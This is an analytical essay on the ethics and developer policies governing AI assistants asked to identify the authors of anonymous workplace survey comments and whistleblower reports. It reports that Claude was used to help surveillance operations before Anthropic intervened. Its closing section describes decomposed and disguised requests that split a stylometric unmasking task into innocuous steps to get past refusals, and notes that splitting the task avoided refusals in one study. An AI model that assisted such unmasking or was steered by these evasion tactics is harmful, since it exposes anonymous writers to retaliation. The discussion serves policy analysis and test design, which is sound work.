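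OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The company does have secrets to protect. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, NDTV reports. An AI assistant that can search all of a company's records can help spies as well as the people investigating them. According to a court filing, the engineer had also used an employee AI tool to look up executives' travel to Saudi Arabia.

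But a strong reason to investigate doesn't justify making the company the only judge of what it finds. The Astra article was about OpenAI's own conduct, and the people under investigation had argued internally against models that hide their reasoning. An outside reviewer could have examined the evidence without making any secrets public. The reviewer might have supported OpenAI's decision, which would have given staff more reason to believe the company hadn't punished dissent.

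Colleagues' beliefs matter even if OpenAI is right about the policy violations. Wang said she feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on" (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, 2026). A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, which he described as sharing a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026).

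### "The company owns the systems"

An employer can object that it owns the survey, the chat channel and the assistant, and that staff know it can read what they write at work. This is a good argument for letting it check who opened a stolen file on its own servers, but not for letting it use the same records to break a promise it made about a survey. A hotel owns its rooms, but it can't rent them out as private and then listen at the door. Owning Slack messages and laptops also doesn't give an employer a claim to what is on an employee's personal phone.

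The objection is stronger in law than in ethics, at least in the United States, where staff may be unable to sue over a broken promise. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, warns that the same may be true of companies' internal policies on raising concerns. But this is a reason to take the promise more seriously when judging a request, because the person who relied on it may have no other protection.

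The wording of an anonymity promise can also leave room for new ways of identifying people. OpenAI tells staff who use its anonymous Integrity Line that it cannot access metadata to identify them. That assurance doesn't cover writing style or the details of a report. The policy also says the company will respect requests for anonymity when staff raise AI safety concerns through the line, and a reasonable employee would take this to rule out style matching.

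### People accused anonymously

An anonymous accusation can be malicious or honestly mistaken. The person accused may face suspension, gossip and months of investigation without knowing who accused him, so he can't point out that his accuser wanted his job or wasn't in the room. In its policy, OpenAI promises a process that is fair to both complainants and the subjects of complaints. The policy doesn't protect people who knowingly raise false concerns.

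These interests are real, but they can often be protected without the accuser's name. If an anonymous report says that the finance director approved duplicate invoices, he needs to know which invoices and have a chance to explain them. The records can clear him whoever made the report. An investigator can also put the director's questions to the reporter through the hotline, and treat the answers with suspicion if they are vague or contradictory.

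The reporter's name matters more when an allegation depends on one person's word. Suppose a report accuses a manager of making a sexual remark when he was alone with an employee. He may guess who the accuser is, but he can't properly answer the allegation unless the investigator can discuss the meeting with both of them. OpenAI's policy says that in Korea the company may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports harassment, and will do so only when necessary. The investigator should ask the reporter whether she is willing to come forward. If she isn't, the investigator can look for other evidence or a pattern of complaints without unmasking her. To protect the manager, the investigator shouldn't discipline him on the anonymous report alone.

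Some reporters deliberately lie. If a report includes a forged invoice, somebody has tried to destroy a colleague's career and may try again, so an independent investigator would have good reason to look for the forger, starting with the invoice. Failing to substantiate a report isn't enough to justify a search. Many honest reporters are mistaken or lack proof, and few people would risk making a report if every unsuccessful one led to a search for its author. The person accused shouldn't conduct the search in either case.

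### Mixed and misstated purposes

The six questions depend heavily on purpose, which is easy to misstate. A manager who wants to punish a critic can say that a comment made him fear for his safety, and may even half believe it. One investigation can also serve several purposes, such as protecting a trade secret and getting rid of an inconvenient employee. A company that had a good reason to identify someone may later find a second use for the name.

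A company's stated purpose should count for less than facts that others can check. An investigation that began before anyone suspected a particular critic is more credible than one that began the day after a critical survey. It also matters whether the company has tried less intrusive steps. If it says it fears violence but hasn't called the police or warned anybody, it probably has another motive.

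Who will receive the name often reveals more about a request than the stated reason does. A manager who fears an attack should be satisfied if the police learn who wrote the comment and he doesn't, but that arrangement wouldn't help a manager who wants revenge. He could still agree to it and then ask for the name anyway, so the restriction has to be built into the process rather than depend on his promise. An AI assistant that gives its answer directly to the person who asked can't keep the name from him.

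## What an AI assistant owes the absent writer

The assistant would search Marta's chat messages, but the operator, not Marta, decides what it works on and who receives the answers. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a research review, calls people in her position non-users, meaning people who don't operate the assistant but whose information it handles or whom its output affects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel and colleagues, argues that there must be limits on what users can get AI systems to do to non-users. It counts an assistant as misaligned if the assistant disproportionately favours the user at society's expense, for example by letting the user dominate other people.

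An argument for treating unmasking as one of those limits has four premises:

1. The writer spoke in reliance on anonymity.
2. Exposure threatens serious interests, both the writer's and those of people whom the report might protect.
3. An operator has authority over its own affairs but can't waive somebody else's claim.
4. By supplying a match, the assistant would contribute materially to the exposure.

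If all four are true, the assistant shouldn't identify the writer. Anyone who doubts that software can owe people anything can read this as a claim that developers shouldn't build assistants that identify writers in such cases.

### When the assistant can't check the promise

The assistant may have only a spreadsheet of comments and an instruction, so it can't check whether the survey invitation told staff that their names would appear next to their answers. But a request to work out names from writing style suggests that the writers expected anonymity, or that the analyst isn't allowed to know who they are. Nobody would need to match signed comments to names, and if the company had a record it was entitled to use, the analyst would look there first.

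This inference can be wrong. Someone may have deleted the column of names by accident, or an employee may have forgotten to sign a note for the suggestion box. In both cases the company can ask who wrote what, so it loses little if the assistant refuses.

An assistant has much less reason to refuse to trace critical comments if the company told staff, before they answered, that it might do so. An employee who then criticises her manager hasn't relied on anonymity. But the notice has to be plain, because nobody would expect a search for critics after reading a line in the privacy policy about using data "to improve the workplace".

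### Trivial and malicious comments

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, quoted in GPPi's *Rethinking Anonymity for the Information Age* (2017), writes that anonymity offers "a safe way for people to act, transact, and participate". For her, what matters is whether others can reach a person. *Beyond the Concept of Anonymity* (2020) objects that this may be too narrow, since identification can itself do harm. The objection seems right at work. Marta's manager sees her every day, so he can already reach her. Anonymity only keeps him from knowing that she criticised him.

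A company has almost no use for the name of the person who wrote a comment like "Meetings run too long." The comment probably won't lose anyone a promotion, but an outsider can't easily tell which comments will enrage a particular manager. The larger harm may fall on other people. If staff learn that the company traced a harmless comment, they'll expect it to trace a serious one, and an employee who notices duplicate invoices may keep quiet.

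In *Protecting Respondent Confidentiality in Litigation Surveys*, the American Association for Public Opinion Research makes a similar point about lawsuits in which one side demands the names of people who answered the other side's survey. It warns that disclosing the names breaks a promise to respondents, and predicts that it may discourage people from taking part in research. The Bangladeshi garment workers reported far more harassment once they could deny having complained, which suggests that the prediction holds for complaints about a supervisor. It may not hold for less sensitive topics, such as opinions about the canteen.

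Anonymity is harder to defend when a comment is malicious. *The Ties That Blind* argues that anonymity is valuable mainly as a means to other goods, and is justified only as far as it achieves them. On this view, someone who uses a hotline to lie has little claim to protection.

The person who calls a text malicious is often its target, as Jes Staley was at Barclays. According to MinterEllison, he also thought the letter he tried to trace fell outside the bank's whistleblowing policy, because the writer didn't claim to be an employee. Three days later, a second letter arrived with similar concerns, purportedly from an employee. He didn't try to identify its author, but the PRA found he recognised that the same people might have sent both. Identifying who wrote the first letter could therefore have exposed who wrote the second.

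An assistant given Staley's account would have heard a plausible story from a senior executive who had at least considered the policy. An assistant should therefore give little weight to an operator's claim that a comment is malicious, and more to evidence it can read for itself, such as a long series of abusive messages.

### What an operator can and can't authorise

A company can tell its assistant to discuss only HR matters or to keep salary bands secret, because these are its own affairs. But only its staff can release it from a promise it made to them, because a promise the company could cancel by instructing its assistant would have been worthless from the start.

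An assistant's loyalty to its operator doesn't cancel its duties to the absent writer. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational assistants should act as fiduciaries, who must serve a beneficiary's best interests as a trustee does. The writer isn't the beneficiary, so the proposal doesn't directly protect her. But even a lawyer who owes a client complete loyalty can't break into the other side's office for that client. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer scientists tend to consider only an agent and its user, while agency law also considers the third party. Under agency law, a principal can't accept the benefits of an agent's actions and reject liability for the harm. But these rules mainly help people who knowingly deal with an agent, and the writer may never know that the assistant exists.

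The employer's best reply is that its staff have accepted monitoring, so it may compare two sets of text it already holds.

One answer comes from Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, not as secrecy. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle". This principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence". An acceptable flow may become unacceptable if any one of these five changes.

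| | Survey comment | Chat message | Assistant's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | An employee | Marta | The assistant |
| Recipient | The company | Her colleagues | The HR analyst |
| Person it is about | The employee | Marta | Marta |
| Type of information | An opinion about the rota | Everyday work | Who criticised the rota |
| Condition | Anonymity | The company may read it | None that Marta accepted |

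Matching a survey comment to its writer creates a new flow of information that breaks the comment's condition of anonymity, even though the company can derive the match from data it already holds. Nissenbaum gives the example of a fitness app that records someone's weight and habits. The app's owner might be able to infer heart disease from this data, but the stricter norms for medical information still apply to that inference.

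The philosopher Jakob Mainz defends an "Inference Principle", which says that someone who has obtained information legitimately can draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Even if he is right, the principle may not help the invented company, which obtained the comments by promising not to find out who wrote them. A company that had made no such promise would have a stronger defense under the principle.

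Consent to monitoring is also a weak justification when people's data reveal things about each other. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) discusses the inherent limits of consent and anonymity as protections. If 11 people in a team of 12 agree to have their writing compared with an anonymous comment and Marta refuses, a comment that resembles none of the 11 people's writing points to her.

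Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that contextual integrity is so indeterminate that, as a legal standard, it would favour companies. Nissenbaum allows a new flow of information to override an established norm if it serves the purposes of the setting well enough, and a well-funded company can usually argue that its new flow does. The invented company might say that it wants to find unhappy employees so it can help them. Diamantis is writing about judges, who at least hear both sides, whereas an assistant has only the operator's account.

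The theory is generally difficult to apply to AI. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) observes that attempts to put it into practice tend to encode fixed norms, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says the relevant norms may be hard to identify in advance when an AI agent works across many settings. A survey that promises anonymity avoids much of this difficulty because the company has written the norm down. The theory gives less guidance about a staff forum where people feel anonymous but nobody has told them they are.

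### What survey researchers promise

Survey researchers have settled a similar question about their own clients. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, and ESOMAR, a research industry association, jointly publish the *International Code on Market, Opinion and Social Research and Data Analytics* (2025). It forbids researchers to give a client personal data unless the respondent has agreed to the transfer and to its specific purpose. A client can be a department of the researcher's own organisation. Researchers must also take steps to prevent anyone from tracing a respondent's "inferred identity", including by using AI or by combining answers with the client's records. The invented company plans to trace respondents by combining their answers with its chat archive.

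Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), members similarly pledge not to disclose information that somebody could use, including through AI, to connect participants with their answers, unless the participants permit it. They also pledge to reject assignments that would breach the code, and they must still protect participants if their research ends up in court. The ICC/ESOMAR code makes an exception for emergency services in life-threatening or abusive situations, as local law defines them.

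Few HR analysts belong to either association. The ICC/ESOMAR code is meant to cover everyone involved in research, including people who use self-service survey tools, but an association has little power over nonmembers. AAPOR's rule is about disclosure, so it doesn't clearly cover a researcher who identifies a respondent and tells nobody.

Still, the codes are good evidence that the operator's authority has limits. Researchers depend on clients for their income, so they have a commercial reason to please them. Yet under the rule, which a business organisation helped write, a client who pays for a survey doesn't get the respondents' names. An assistant that applied the same rule to a staff survey would be following an established professional standard rather than one its developer had made up.

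### The analyst who receives the same order

If the company gave the order to the HR analyst instead, she should at least ask who approved it and whether it fits the promise in the invitation. If nobody can give her a good answer, she should refuse. She would deserve some sympathy if she complied because she feared for her job, but an assistant doesn't have that excuse because it has no salary to lose.

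Employees often do what they are told. When Staley's office passed a copy of the letter's envelope to Barclays' security team, the team sent it to a colleague in the United States. Firstpost's *Barclays CEO fined $1.5 million for trying to unmask whistleblower* reports that this colleague's contacts supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage. The team then tried and failed to get video of the person who bought the postage.

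Yet the search had to go through several people, any of whom could have objected, and some of Staley's senior colleagues did. An assistant that can compare the whole archive in minutes removes most of those opportunities to object. If it also never declines, only the person giving the order has to consider whether to go ahead.

An AI assistant is only partly comparable to a human analyst. The analyst can read the survey invitation, phone the vendor, and notice that the manager has been looking for a reason to get rid of a particular employee. She is also accountable for her decision. The assistant knows much less, so it has reason to be careful about helping, but also to be modest about its own judgement.

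### "Someone else will do it"

The assistant's refusal may change very little for a determined employer, which can try an open-weight model on its own computers. Such models were among the best in the AgentDoxx test, and the employer already has the chat archive.

The operator's ability to use another model doesn't make the assistant's contribution acceptable, just as a locksmith who opens a flat for a burglar isn't excused because another locksmith could have done it. But it does affect how much good a refusal does, which depends on how many refused operators give up. Nobody seems to have measured how many do. A manager who asks on impulse seems more likely to drop the idea than a company that has planned a search, since somebody has to install the other model, give it the archive and take responsibility.

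The assistant can also help identify a writer without giving a name. In a 1999 article excerpted by InterPARES Trust, Nissenbaum argues that protecting anonymity now means withholding whatever combination of details lets others reach a person. "One of the two people who cover the Porto client, probably the newer one" is such a combination. Even a weak match can do harm. A manager who hears "probably Marta" may treat her differently even if the probability is only 48%, and that would harm her whether or not she wrote the comment.

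The premise is weakest when the assistant reveals nothing new, for instance because the writer has already told the whole team that she wrote the comment.

### Reasoning by policy

Assistants help with many requests that affect absent people, and an assistant that refused them all would be nearly useless, so the writer's absence can't be a sufficient reason to refuse. *TrustMI* (2026), a paper on how assistants trust their users, lists cases in which the consequences fall on a specific other person and the assistant has only the user's account. In one, a user wants to complain to the landlord about a neighbour, and in another, a user wants to prepare for a difficult conversation with an employee.

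Since the assistant can't verify one operator's story, it can ask which response would be best across everyone likely to send the same instruction. Let *g* be the share of them who have a good reason, *b* the average benefit of a match in those cases, and *h* the average harm in the others. Supplying matches does more good than harm overall if

*g* × *b* > (1 − *g*) × *h*

Most people who complain about a noisy neighbour probably do have one, and the landlord can ask the neighbour for their side. So *g* is high and *h* is low. Suppose instead that 1,000 operators want to match critical survey comments to names, and that 50 of them face a genuine threat of violence while the rest want to know who their critics are. Then *g* is 5%, and helping all of them would do more good than harm only if the benefit in each genuine case were more than 19 times the harm in each of the others.

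If the assistant supplies a match only to operators who mention a threat, other operators may learn to mention one. If 200 of the other 950 start to claim falsely that they feel unsafe, only 50 of the 250 operators who mention a threat are telling the truth, and the benefit, *b*, has to be more than four times the harm. Preventing a shooting would easily meet that condition, but *b* includes only what the match adds to calling the police and checking the vendor's records, which may be very little. The comment itself is also better evidence than the operator's story, because a manager would have to forge the text to pass off a complaint about the rota as a threat.

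This way of reasoning suits AI models particularly well because copies of the same model tend to respond alike to similar instructions, so a model's decision works more like a rule than a single choice. An analyst who misjudges a request harms people at one company, but a model is likely to repeat the mistake wherever it gets similar instructions.

One problem is that nobody has published data on who sends such instructions, so any value for *g* is a guess. Another is that honest operators are also burdened because of what dishonest ones might do. A pharmacist likewise asks everyone for a prescription, including honest customers, and people accept this because the inconvenience is small compared with the danger. In the survey case the burden is usually small too, because an honest company can fix its rota without knowing the writer's name. It would be much larger for a company that had a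 good reason to identify the writer and no other way to do so.

### The case for deferring to the operator

On the opposing view, an AI assistant shouldn't make these judgements. Legislatures and courts decide how far an employer can go, and within those limits the company decides, because it knows the workplace and can take legal advice. If it gets this wrong, regulators can fine it and employees can sometimes sue. Nobody elected the assistant's developer, whose rule might apply in dozens of countries with different laws. Spain, for example, forbids even attempting to identify an anonymous whistleblower, while Japan allows justified attempts.

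Some of Gabriel and colleagues' own points support this view. They note that developers often decide privately which principles to use in training their models, and they count a system as misaligned if it favours society at the user's expense by unduly limiting the user's freedom. They also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wants "broad bounds set by society that are hard to break, and then user choice". A company could argue that any style comparison the law permits is within those bounds.

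But deferring to the company relies on somebody holding it to account, and a private match can easily go unnoticed. Regulators made Barclays report such searches and required the directors responsible for whistleblowing to vouch personally for the bank's systems, according to the Bank of England. Most employers have no such obligations, and an employee who never learns of a match can't complain about it.

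It is also unclear whom the assistant would be deferring to. At Barclays, Staley wanted the writer's name, but compliance staff wanted him not to pursue it. An assistant that obeys whoever types the instruction defers to someone who may be acting against the organisation's own policy. The promise of anonymity made to all staff probably better reflects what the organisation has decided.

An assistant that declines to identify the writer also claims less authority than the objection suggests. The company can still look for the writer by other means, and the assistant hasn't reported the company to anyone. Secretly giving a false name would be much harder to defend, because the assistant would be deceiving its operator and might get an innocent person into trouble.

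Gabriel and colleagues think the best principles for AI would come from a fair process of public deliberation. Neither a developer's private rule nor an operator's instruction meets that standard. Whistleblower laws come closer, and where they forbid trying to identify the writer, an assistant that defers to the law will refuse an operator's request to do it.

An assistant has a much stronger reason to defer when a legitimate process has already weighed the writer's interests. If a judge has heard arguments on the writer's behalf and authorised a comparison of writing samples to find out who sent a threat, an assistant that still refused would substitute its developer's judgement for the court's.

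## What AI developers' rules say about identifying anonymous people

Developers have already set out part of what an assistant owes the absent writer in two kinds of document. A usage policy sets conditions for customers, and the developer can cut off a customer who breaks them. A model specification describes how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec.

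A model may answer a request that breaches the policy, because it misjudges the request or lacks the facts, and it may refuse one that the policy allows. Anthropic tells customers that triggering one of its automatic blocks doesn't by itself mean they have violated the policy.

### Who is bound by Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products. This includes businesses that build software on its models, customers who reach the models through a cloud provider, and end users of other companies' products. If the invented company's HR assistant ran on Claude, the policy would bind the company, the HR analyst and the firm that sold them the software.

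Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may get into trouble for what its users do. An HR vendor faces a similar risk if a client uses its survey-summary tool to look for critics.

Anthropic can warn customers who break the rules, or limit, suspend or end their access. Marta gains little from this, because the policy gives her no claim against her employer and Anthropic doesn't promise to tell people that a customer has identified them.

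### The purpose condition

The most relevant clause forbids customers to "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) summarises it for German product teams as a ban on identifying people in order to harm them.

Identifying a writer is therefore not enough to breach the clause. Under it, a historian can try to find out who wrote an unsigned pamphlet, and a review site can check its suspicion that one person wrote 200 reviews.

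The invented company probably doesn't intend to harass anyone, so the clause applies only if the company wants to harm or surveil the writers. The company could argue that a formal warning for a rude comment is ordinary discipline rather than harm. Anthropic doesn't limit "harm" to unlawful harm, though, and an employee who loses a promotion is plainly worse off. But if every disadvantage counted, a company couldn't identify a man who sends a colleague abusive anonymous messages, because it would then discipline him. A sensible reading has to exclude justified harm, and the policy has no test for it.

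Anthropic doesn't define "surveil" either. It could mean watching someone over time, in which case a single match isn't surveillance. But it seems better to read it as including secretly finding out what particular employees think of their managers, because the same part of the policy treats the analysis of old data as a way of tracking people. On that reading, the company's plan is surveillance even if nobody is ever punished.

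The words "in order to" also make the clause depend on intention rather than outcome. Suppose the company identifies Marta because it sincerely wants to support unhappy employees, then passes her over for promotion a year later. It had no forbidden purpose when it ran the comparison. A rule based on whether the company had promised anonymity would be easier to apply, because an operator can misstate its purpose but can't change its survey invitation after people have answered.

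### A tracking rule without a purpose condition

Another rule in the same section bars customers from acting to "target or track a person" without consent, even if they have no harmful purpose. This includes, for example, monitoring someone's online activities, communications or associations. Anthropic applies the rule to both live monitoring and "analysis of previously collected data". The team's chat archive is such data, and Cornelißen concludes that the rule covers searching old chat logs to track individuals just as it covers following them live.

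The company could reply that it isn't tracking anybody, only asking one question about one comment. This is somewhat convincing, although "target" is broader than "track". It would be less convincing to claim that staff consented to the search by accepting that the company may read the chat channel. The rule also matters to the 11 people who didn't write the comment, because the assistant analyses their messages too.

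Cornelißen advises companies to have consent or another legal basis for analysing individual employees' communications, but Anthropic's rule mentions only consent. A German employer might therefore satisfy its works council and have a legal basis other than consent under data protection law, and still not meet Anthropic's condition. Asking staff for consent might not solve this, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse.

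Other parts of the policy can apply whatever the operator's purpose. Customers may not break the law, so tracing an anonymous hotline report in Spain, where even a failed attempt is an infringement, also breaches Anthropic's policy. They may not circumvent the guardrails of other services, which arguably covers an analyst who turns to style matching because the survey platform hides who wrote what. They also may not build tools designed for surveillance the policy forbids, so a vendor could breach the policy by developing an "identify the author" button, even before any employer has used it.

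### What the exceptions allow

Anthropic says the section doesn't prohibit aggregated or anonymised analysis, analysis that people have agreed to, content moderation, authorised security research or journalism. None of these activities is exempt if someone uses it for a forbidden purpose, so the list mostly illustrates what the rules already allow.

The exception probably covers a journalist who tries to identify the creator of Bitcoin in order to inform the public, even if the person he names may become a target for thieves. It wouldn't cover a columnist who publishes a private critic's name so that readers will abuse her.

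Aggregated analysis would let the HR assistant report that several people find the rota unfair. But Anthropic sets no minimum group size, so "Both people who cover the Porto client are unhappy" could pass for a summary, even though it tells the manager what two particular employees think.

Workplace investigations aren't on the list of exceptions. Leaving them out doesn't forbid them, but an employer has to show that its search breaks none of the rules.

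Unless the police have negotiated their own terms with Anthropic, which some government customers can do, an HR department could have more freedom than they do to find out who wrote a violent threat. A company that compares writing styles to learn who threatened to bring a gun to the office wants to prevent harm, so the unmasking clause probably allows it, though the tracking rule might not. If the police used Claude for the same comparison, they would violate a ban on suggesting whom to investigate, although the policy allows them to do legal research.

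### When a match affects somebody's job

Anthropic imposes extra duties on customers who use its models for recommendations in high-risk areas. These areas include employment, which covers promoting people, evaluating their performance or behaviour, and disciplining or dismissing them. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before it leads to a decision. The customer must also tell the person the decision is about that AI helped produce it.

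These duties clearly apply if the company asks the assistant whether to discipline Marta for her comment. They may not apply if it asks only who wrote the comment, because Anthropic excludes internal research, summaries and analysis that aren't the final recommendation. A manager could receive Marta's name as internal analysis, decide himself not to promote her, and never tell her that an AI was involved. She could argue that attributing the comment to her was already an evaluation of her behaviour, but the company could make a good case that the exclusion applies.

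Even where the duties apply, they protect her from a bad decision but not from exposure, because the reviewer also learns her name. The reviewer needs experience in the relevant field, which for a disciplinary decision is presumably HR, but an experienced HR manager may know nothing about likelihood ratios.

### How the wording has changed

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, had no clause on unmasking anonymous people, but it did forbid violating privacy law and misusing private information. The table compares it with the current policy.

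| | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying anonymous people | No specific rule | Barred for harassment, intimidation, surveillance or harm |
| Tracking people without consent | Covers location, emotional state and communication | Covers location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications and associations, including in old data |
| Scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour | Barred | Barred without notification or consent |
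| Who must learn that AI was used | Customers or end users | Anyone who receives the advice or is the subject of the decision |

At least one change loosened the policy. In 2024 it barred companies outright from using Claude to score their employees' trustworthiness, but they can now do so if they notify the employees or get their consent. The 2024 rule would clearly have barred a "loyalty rating" based partly on who probably wrote which survey comments. An employer could now try to defend such a rating by announcing it in advance, although the unmasking clause might still forbid it.

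The change to the disclosure duty helps employees more. In the invented company, the end user is the HR analyst, who already knows she is using an AI, so the 2024 wording did not help Marta. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (August 2025) explained that the high-risk duties applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses, which left it unclear whether they applied to an employer's internal tool. The current wording expressly includes the subject of a decision.

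Anthropic nevertheless says in its *2026 Usage Policy update*, published on 8 October 2026, that most of the latest changes clarify existing rules. It also says its requirements for high-risk recommendations haven't changed, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*. But the same article reports that the previous policy, in force from September 2025, required disclosure when the AI's output went directly to individuals. The new wording therefore does appear to add something for an employee whose manager reads the output and then makes a decision about her, because the output doesn't go directly to her.

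### Claude's constitution

Under the version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should give weight to instructions from its "principals", which are Anthropic, operators and users. It should treat an operator's instructions much like those of a fairly trusted employer. It can follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one, but it should give the operator less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows.

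Some protections for users hold whatever the operator wants. For example, Claude shouldn't help an operator act in clearly illegal ways against users, such as by collecting their data without authorisation. Marta may have been a user earlier, when she asked the HR assistant about her holiday allowance. But she is a third party when the analyst asks it who wrote the comment about the rota, so these protections don't clearly cover her then.

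She then depends on more general principles. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the interests of people who aren't its principals, and says a good professional doesn't harm third parties on a principal's behalf. Claude should also weigh privacy and freedom from undue surveillance, among other values. But unmasking someone isn't one of the few things the constitution absolutely prohibits, so the outcome depends on Claude's judgement.

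That judgement should be fairly easy in the running example, because the operator has told the assistant to identify who wrote anonymous criticism and given no reason that would justify it. It is easier still for the hotline report if the request comes from the finance director whom the report accuses. Both judgements become harder if the operator calls the text "unsigned feedback" and doesn't mention a survey or a hotline.

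### OpenAI's Model Spec and usage policies

OpenAI's Model Spec gives OpenAI's own rules the most authority, followed by instructions from developers who build on its models (roughly, the operators) and then those from users. In the 2025 versions, developers couldn't override the privacy rule. Under that rule, the model shouldn't provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and must consider context when judging what is private.

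Who wrote an anonymous complaint in a staff survey seems private, so the rule arguably bars the comparison. But the rule fits requests to look something up better than requests to work something out. An official's personal phone number is in some record before anybody asks for it, while the match with Marta doesn't exist until the assistant makes it. OpenAI could make the rule much clearer by mentioning inferred authorship.

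OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to monitor or profile people, or to aggregate or distribute their private information, without those people's authorisation. The ban applies whatever the purpose, so an employer couldn't justify identifying someone by citing good intentions. It would have to argue that who wrote a single comment isn't private information, or that its staff had authorised the search. The policies also forbid automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review, but this has little effect if the AI supplies a name and a manager makes the decision.

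### Google, Microsoft, Meta and DeepSeek

Google's generative AI policy (December 2024 version) prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services prohibits ongoing surveillance, persistent tracking, and real-time or near-real-time identification without consent. Microsoft's wording may not cover a single comparison of last month's comments with old chat messages, which Anthropic's wording covers by including previously collected data.

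Meta's policy for Llama 4, an open-weight model from 2025, forbids users from inferring private information about people, including their identity, unless they have the legal right. Of the three, this rule comes closest to describing what the HR assistant does. But whether it forbids that use depends on local law, which in many countries doesn't prohibit an employer from matching a survey comment to an employee. Meta also can't see how a company uses the model on its own computers.

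DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the model for. A company that runs R1 itself only has to follow the law.

The table shows how these customer rules apply to the invented company's survey and to a search for whoever wrote the double-invoice report in Spain. Developers revise their rules often, and only Anthropic's are from November 2026.

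| Developer | Matching critical survey comments | Tracing the hotline report in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Arguably barred, with a strong case | Clearly barred |
| OpenAI | Arguably barred | Clearly barred |
| Google | Arguably barred | Clearly barred |
| Microsoft | Silent on a single match, arguably barred if repeated | Clearly barred |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Depends on local law | Clearly barred |
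| DeepSeek (R1) | Silent | Silent |

The last column is so uniform because every policy except DeepSeek's licence forbids illegal uses. In a country that bans retaliation but not the search itself, the policies would apply to the hotline report much as they do to the survey comments, and Anthropic's purpose condition would matter more. A finance director who asks for his accuser's name has an obvious motive for revenge, and if revenge is his purpose, the condition clearly bars the search.

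### Whether models and customers follow the rules

Some customers plainly don't follow these rules. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises a report in which Anthropic listed surveillance operations that it found and disrupted between January and July 2026. State-linked organisations, their contractors and commercial spyware vendors had used Claude to build and run surveillance, some of it aimed at dissidents living abroad. Claude had evidently helped with at least part of this work before Anthropic stepped in.

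Three researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance, responded by urging AI companies to act on disclosure and notification, detection and refusal, and the preservation of evidence. Notification would help anonymous writers most if companies notified the people a customer had targeted. Detection may work less well for them, because a single spreadsheet of survey comments looks like ordinary HR work and leaves fewer traces than a surveillance operation that runs for months.

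Desai and colleagues found low refusal rates when they asked models to name authors, which suggests that the models rarely treat a text's anonymity as a sufficient reason to refuse. These rates don't measure compliance with the developers' rules, because the prompt gave no harmful purpose and Anthropic's unmasking clause doesn't forbid naming an author unless the purpose is harmful.

A test of how a model responds to operators' requests would place it in a fictional company's HR software and change one fact at a time, such as whether the survey promised anonymity, what reason the operator gives, or whether the comment contains a threat. The comments and chat messages could be invented, because the test would measure whether the model agrees to look for the writer, rather than whether it finds the right person. The test would also need to include legitimate requests, because otherwise a model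 that refused everything would get a perfect score.

A test that changes only the stated reason for a request would show how much the purpose condition protects anonymous writers in practice. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests to identify a critic, but only 20% when the operator adds that it wants to "support" the writer. Any manager who learned to add that phrase could usually get the name. The test should also count partial answers, such as narrowing the team down to two people.

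## Identification built from harmless-looking steps

An operator that wants to identify a critic can hide the search instead of making up a reason for it. One way is a decomposed request, which splits the task into steps that each look harmless but together produce a result the assistant would refuse to give directly. Another is a disguised request, which gives the task an innocent name. The invented company might disguise a list of suspected writers by asking its HR assistant for a "communication style report" that shows, beside each survey comment, the employee whose chat messages resemble it most.

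An assistant can also identify someone when nobody wants it to. Suppose an analyst asks whether workload explains the criticism in a survey. The assistant combines the comments with the rota and replies that most of the complaints come from a part-timer who joined in March. If the team has only one such person, the analyst now knows who wrote them.

*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) points out that harmless fragments can together reveal things that no single source contains. All three problems arise for this reason. Li also found, when re-identifying the interviewed scientists, that splitting the task can avoid refusals.

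### InferLink

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, built a test called InferLink to measure how often AI agents link anonymous records to identified people, whether or not they are asked to. Each case has two invented tables of ten people, one anonymous and one with identities. Exactly one person appears in both. The tables share no ID number but have five features in common. Three are broad, such as the time someone starts work, and two are rarer, such as entry to a restricted area. Each table also has four features of its own, which the agent needs for its task.

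Ko and colleagues varied three things:

- **Cue type:** the shared features describe personal traits and habits, places and times, or a mixture.
- **Task framing:** the user asks for an ordinary analysis or for an identification.
- **Prior knowledge:** a user who wants an identification either asks for anyone who appears in both tables or specifies a target.

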